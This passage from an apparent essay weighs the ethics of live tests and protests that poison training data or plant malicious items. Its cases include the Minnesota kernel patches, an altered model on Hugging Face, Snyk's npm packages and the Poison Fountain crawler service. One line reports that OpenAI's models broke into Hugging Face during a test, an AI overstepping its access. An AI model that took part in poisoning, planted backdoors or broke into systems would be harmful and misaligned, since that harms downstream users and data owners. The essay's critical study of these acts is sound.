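The argument that contained tests miss things is stronger when the tests concern people. Gyevnár and colleagues kept their poisoned datasets private and accepted that this limited the experiment, but they believe it is the only ethical way to test data poisoning under realistic conditions. Their subjects were AI agents, which behaved as if the datasets were public. Human moderators and downloaders are harder to test this way, so a live test might reveal something about them that a contained one would not.

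Testers need permission even though attackers don't ask for it, because the people at risk have agreed to neither the attack nor the test. That attackers don't ask is still a good reason to want tests. Alex Birsan's test of package names succeeded even though every target had consented. Real attacks also provide some of the same evidence. The fake OpenAI release on Hugging Face showed, without a researcher having to plant a malicious repository, that someone could push one to the top of the trending list.

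### What live tests cost other people

Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, replied on the same mailing list, asking whether Tesio had any consideration for people who review patches in their spare time in the evening (Tarreau, 2021, *Re*). Tarreau wrote that everyone already knew the kernel needed more reviewers and that "demonstrating a well-known weakness is easy." Tarreau thought offering to help with reviews would have been harder and more useful.

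The study's deception made it predictable that the maintainers would recheck 190 honest patches. Once a contributor has knowingly sent flawed patches, a careful maintainer has reason to doubt the earlier ones too. That makes it harder to defend the study by saying that a few short patches took up little time and that the maintainers chose to do the recheck. The argument about volunteers' time is weaker on a model hub, because nobody has to review an upload before it appears. The work falls instead on people who investigate suspicious files, such as the JFrog team that ran a decoy computer to study what may have been another researcher's model.

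The risk to outsiders is the more serious objection. In *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, Linderud, Torres-Arias and two other security specialists asked the conference to reconsider the paper. They warned that programs that copy patches from the newest kernel into older versions still in use might copy a flawed patch and miss the later correction. They also noted that nothing in the public record showed which patches were malicious, so nobody else could check.

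The researchers answer that reviewers stopped all three flawed patches in discussion, before any entered the code. This defends the study's outcome well but its design less well, because outsiders were safe only if the researchers or the reviewers acted in time. The conference committee could not agree on whether the maintainers counted as human subjects, but it had no doubt that the study had violated the autonomy of secondary stakeholders, people affected by research that does not study them.

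Defenders can also argue that these outsiders gain if a test leads to better checking. But checking improves only if someone can act on the result, and showing again that volunteer reviewers are scarce does little to fix the shortage.

The greatest difficulty on a hub is that a tester cannot recall a file once people have copied it or trained on it. The usual reply is that a harmless file doesn't need recalling. That works well for code, which can simply record that it ran, but less well for training data, because a harmless dataset would not show whether people notice a harmful one.

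Planted files also distort the counts of real attacks, and Gooding argues that incidents like Snyk's draw attention away from genuine threats. Testers could reduce the distortion by publishing the hashes of their files once a test ends, so that people counting attacks could exclude them. Investigators would still have wasted time on the files before then.

### Telling a few insiders first

A compromise between a secret test and an open one is to get agreement from a few trusted insiders beforehand, plant only a harmless item, and plan in advance how to remove it and whom to tell. The Minnesota researchers Wu and Lu (2021) came to accept part of this. When they withdrew their paper, they wrote that researchers should approach community leaders first, so that the leaders know about the work and approve its goals and methods.

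Help Net Security's *University of Minnesota researchers fail to understand consent* describes two other ways the researchers could have run their study. They could have started an open-source project, mixed flawed contributions with everyone else's, and removed any that passed review at the final approval stage. Or they could have worked with the Linux Foundation, whose administrators would have known which patches to filter out before release. The article calls both designs better than what happened but "still not completely ethical", because reviewers who donated their time in good faith would still have been subjects of an experiment they knew nothing about.

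It matters which insiders know about a test. Four conference reviewers rated the Minnesota paper in the top 5% of submissions. One briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, and nobody followed it up. The university's ethics board ruled only after the experiment was over, and the conference committee later found that the board had received too little detail. None of these people was responsible for the kernel or its users. The conference has since created an ethics committee that can reject a paper whatever its technical merit. This may deter researchers, but the review still happens after the experiment.

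The compromise suits the Linux kernel because every patch goes through a final approval step, where an informed insider can stop it. On Hugging Face, a public file is available as soon as someone uploads it. Staff who knew about a test could watch the file and take it down, but strangers might already have downloaded it, and the staff might have no way to warn them.

Anonymous downloads also make the results hard to interpret. Suppose someone uploads the feed seller's dataset as a test, and it gets 2,400 downloads and no complaints. Suppose also that 240 of those downloads are by people who use the data, that 60 of them notice the bad answers, and that each of the 60 has a 2% chance of reporting the problem. The chance of no reports is then 0.98^60, or about 30%, compared with 100% if nobody had noticed. Silence is therefore only about three times as likely when nobody notices the problem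 as when 60 people do. These numbers are invented, but the tester wouldn't know the true ones.

A hub could get around this by recruiting volunteers. It might ask 200 developers to agree to receive one altered dataset in place of a genuine one at some point in the next year. Only their accounts would receive it, and the hub would tell them within days, before they published any model, so no farmer would get bad advice. If 60 of them reported the problem, the tester could estimate the reporting rate at about 30%, give or take six percentage points. The volunteers would be more careful than average, especially at first, so the estimate would probably be too high, but it would be better than having none.

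### Six questions to ask about a test

The arguments on both sides come down to six questions about any particular test:

1. **Consent:** Who agreed to it, and do they include the people who bear the risk?
2. **Labeling:** Could someone who found the item tell what it was?
3. **Harm of the payload:** What is the worst the item could do to someone who used it?
4. **Reversibility:** Can the tester undo the effects, including copies and trained models?
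5. **Disclosure:** Whom did the tester tell afterwards, and how soon?
6. **Containment:** Would a contained test have answered the same question?

One further case is useful for comparison because its payload was trivial. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on Schneier on Security, quotes a technology journalist who describes spending 20 minutes on a web page that ranked tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. The journalist took first place, and the other contestants were invented or were real colleagues who had given permission. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. That speed suggests the chatbots found the page through a web search and had not trained on it, despite the post's title.

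| Test | Consent | Label | Harm of the payload | Reversible? | Disclosure | Would a contained test do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's kernel patches | None | None | Security flaws in Linux, if accepted | Yes, as no flawed patch went in, though reviewers lost time | General findings, but no debriefing of the reviewers | Yes, according to IEEE S&P |
| Mithril's altered language model | None | Partial, with no mention of the false answer | One false fact | No, people had downloaded it over 40 times | Public announcement | Yes, for showing that a benchmark misses the edit |
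| Snyk's npm packages | None from Cursor | None | Loss of passwords and keys | No | After others noticed | Not entirely, but a harmless payload would |
| Spira and colleagues' registered names | Ethics board only | None reported | Slight, as the public skills were working copies | Mostly, as they removed the skills | Companies told before publication | For most of it |
| Gyevnár and colleagues' private datasets | No outsiders at risk | None | False research findings, in private | Yes | Published, with the data on request | It was contained |
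| The hot dog page | The real people it named | None | A silly falsehood | Mostly, by deleting the page | Published account | No, if the aim was to test live chatbots |

Harm and reversibility should weigh most, so counting the favorable answers in each row would be misleading. The Minnesota patches and the hot dog page both went unlabeled to people who had not agreed to a test, but a security flaw in Linux could harm millions of people, while a false hot dog ranking harms almost nobody. Missing consent is a discourtesy when the payload is trivial or the tester can undo its effects. Otherwise, nothing the tester does later can make up for it. By that standard, Snyk's packages were interference, whatever Snyk hoped to learn. Spira and colleagues' public skills were close to harmless, and the weak point of their test is that they may have briefly filled a GitHub account with harmful instructions.

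The questions also conflict with each other. A clear label protects downloaders but ruins a test of whether they would notice the problem unaided. A harmless payload also protects them but cannot show whether a hub's scanners would stop a harmful one.

Disclosing a test can also cause harm, which is easier to overlook. If a tester planted a backdoor and then published its trigger, developers could check their models for it, but anyone could use it against models whose owners hadn't heard about it. Keeping the trigger private would leave those owners unable to check. In Minnesota, the researchers delayed releasing the flawed patches until they had consent from the maintainers whose replies would be revealed. They were right to wait, though the delay also shows how much the study was about individuals.

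Taking down the file can also hinder disclosure because it removes the file's page. Leaving a notice in the page's place would solve that with almost no effort.

### Poisoning as protest

A protester who poisons data intends the damage, so most of the six questions don't address the purpose of the act. People who defend this kind of protest say that the damage is justified.

*In the face of rampant AI* (2026) argues that poisoning may be ethical, even where it is illegal, if AI companies operate with state approval in ways that damage people's privacy, copyright, work or safety. Claire Tanner and two colleagues at Monash University in Australia wrote the essay for The Conversation, and Stuff reprinted it. They place poisoning in a tradition of workplace sabotage that includes hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls and farm workers breaking machinery. They also cite Rosa Parks and the philosopher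 John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system".

Poisoning does not fit Rawls's own account of civil disobedience well. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), civil disobedience is a public act that appeals to the majority's sense of justice, and participants accept the legal consequences. Boycotters ask the public to make a decision, whereas poison works best when nobody finds it, and its damage does not depend on persuading anyone. Poison Fountain does announce itself, but as a weapon, and its members stay anonymous. Workplace sabotage is a closer comparison, although it can be easier to detect, as when a hotel guest tastes salt in his coffee.

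Tanner and her colleagues raise the main objection themselves. People trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it protests. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* also warns of collateral damage. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search assistant told users that President Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President Vance. According to Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026), the story came from r/PoisonAI, a Reddit forum with 34,000 members. Its moderator told the Brazilian magazine that hatred of generative AI was the only reason for starting it. The assistant found the story by searching, so no model learned it, but it reached users rather than the companies the forum opposes.

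Some poisoning avoids this problem because it affects only people who take something without permission. Thomson, an Australian researcher in visual communication, compares artists' poisoned pictures with the make-up patterns that protesters wear to defeat facial recognition, and sees both as answers to an intrusion on people's rights. Artists who use Nightshade alter their own work, and someone who only looks at the picture loses nothing. Similarly, FunPoison does not affect people who only run the code. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) extends the argument to writing and defends poisoning as a rough response to unequal ownership of data and violations of privacy. If everyone wants your data, it suggests, "oblige them". This argument is easy to accept when people alter their own words, but harder to accept when they fill the web with false statements about medicine or code.

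Poison Fountain is interference, and it affects even crawlers that follow the rules. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. Zhang and colleagues found that Poison Fountain's own server returns generated text even when a crawler requests that file, so the crawler receives no instruction to stay away. Crawlers that have stored the output include Common Crawl's. Because the service generates new text for each request, nobody can remove its output by searching for copies of a known page. Zhang and colleagues also tried six language models as error-checkers, but the models agreed poorly with human reviewers. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the humans scored 0.92 with one another.

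Cleaning such data is therefore expensive, and large companies can best afford it. In *Poison Fountain*, a Hacker News discussion that atomic128 started, the commenter Ifkaluva pointed out that the big laboratories have whole divisions working on data quality. Another commenter, ersiees, asked whether poisoning would cement their dominance. Small developers and academics who rely on shared datasets would suffer more than the companies Poison Fountain targets.

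Website owners who join in also lose some control, because each new version of Poison Fountain takes effect on their sites without them doing anything. A commenter called hamburglar warned that forwarding requests to someone else's server is a good way to end up publishing material that its author doesn't want to host themselves.

The strongest defense of Poison Fountain is its website's claim that machine intelligence threatens humanity. If that is true and poisoning would delay the danger, some unreliable chatbots might be acceptable. On Hacker News, bmacho argued that every period in which AI is worse gives people more time for real action, while fathermarz replied that developers would carry on regardless, with less stable and less safe models. Who is right depends on whether poison makes models less capable or only less reliable. Subtle errors in code and facts seem more likely to make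 them less reliable, which is a poor result for anyone worried about dangerous machines. Nobody has shown that the campaign has changed a commercial model, so its benefit is speculative for now, but the false pages are already in the public archive.

Website owners can also refuse less destructively by blocking AI crawlers, which withholds their data without misleading anyone. Zhang and colleagues report that more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, had chosen to do this by July 2025. Blocking fails against crawlers that disguise themselves, which is the best argument for poisoning one's own work, but the option to block weakens the case for poisoning data that everyone else uses. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, an article on a Polish digital-humanities blog, agrees that AI systems are easy to fool, but finds it hard to see how fooling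 them resists the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-made content.

### Calling it a test

Poison Fountain's organizers do not claim to be testing anything, but some others who plant false data do. The Gupta Log called the reported Hugging Face dataset a test of infrastructure, and Exame describes the rabies story as an experiment. The feed seller could make a similar claim if caught.

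Poisoned rows train a model the same way whatever the uploader calls them. The uploader's purpose matters only through what they do besides uploading the file. A real tester has a question the upload can answer, a way to observe the result, an end date, and someone to report to who can fix the problem. A researcher can write all of this down beforehand and leave a dated copy with the hub or an ethics board. Without such a record, outsiders have little reason to believe an explanation offered only after the poisoning is discovered, even if it is true.

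A genuine test can still be interference, as OpenAI's was when its models broke into Hugging Face.

The hot dog page and the rabies story were almost the same act. In both cases, people put a falsehood on the web to see whether an AI system would repeat it, and one did. But the journalist chose a subject on which a wrong answer would hurt nobody, asked the real people named on the page beforehand, and explained the trick publicly. The forum's members lied about a president's death, and some DuckDuckGo users got the lie as an answer to a question.
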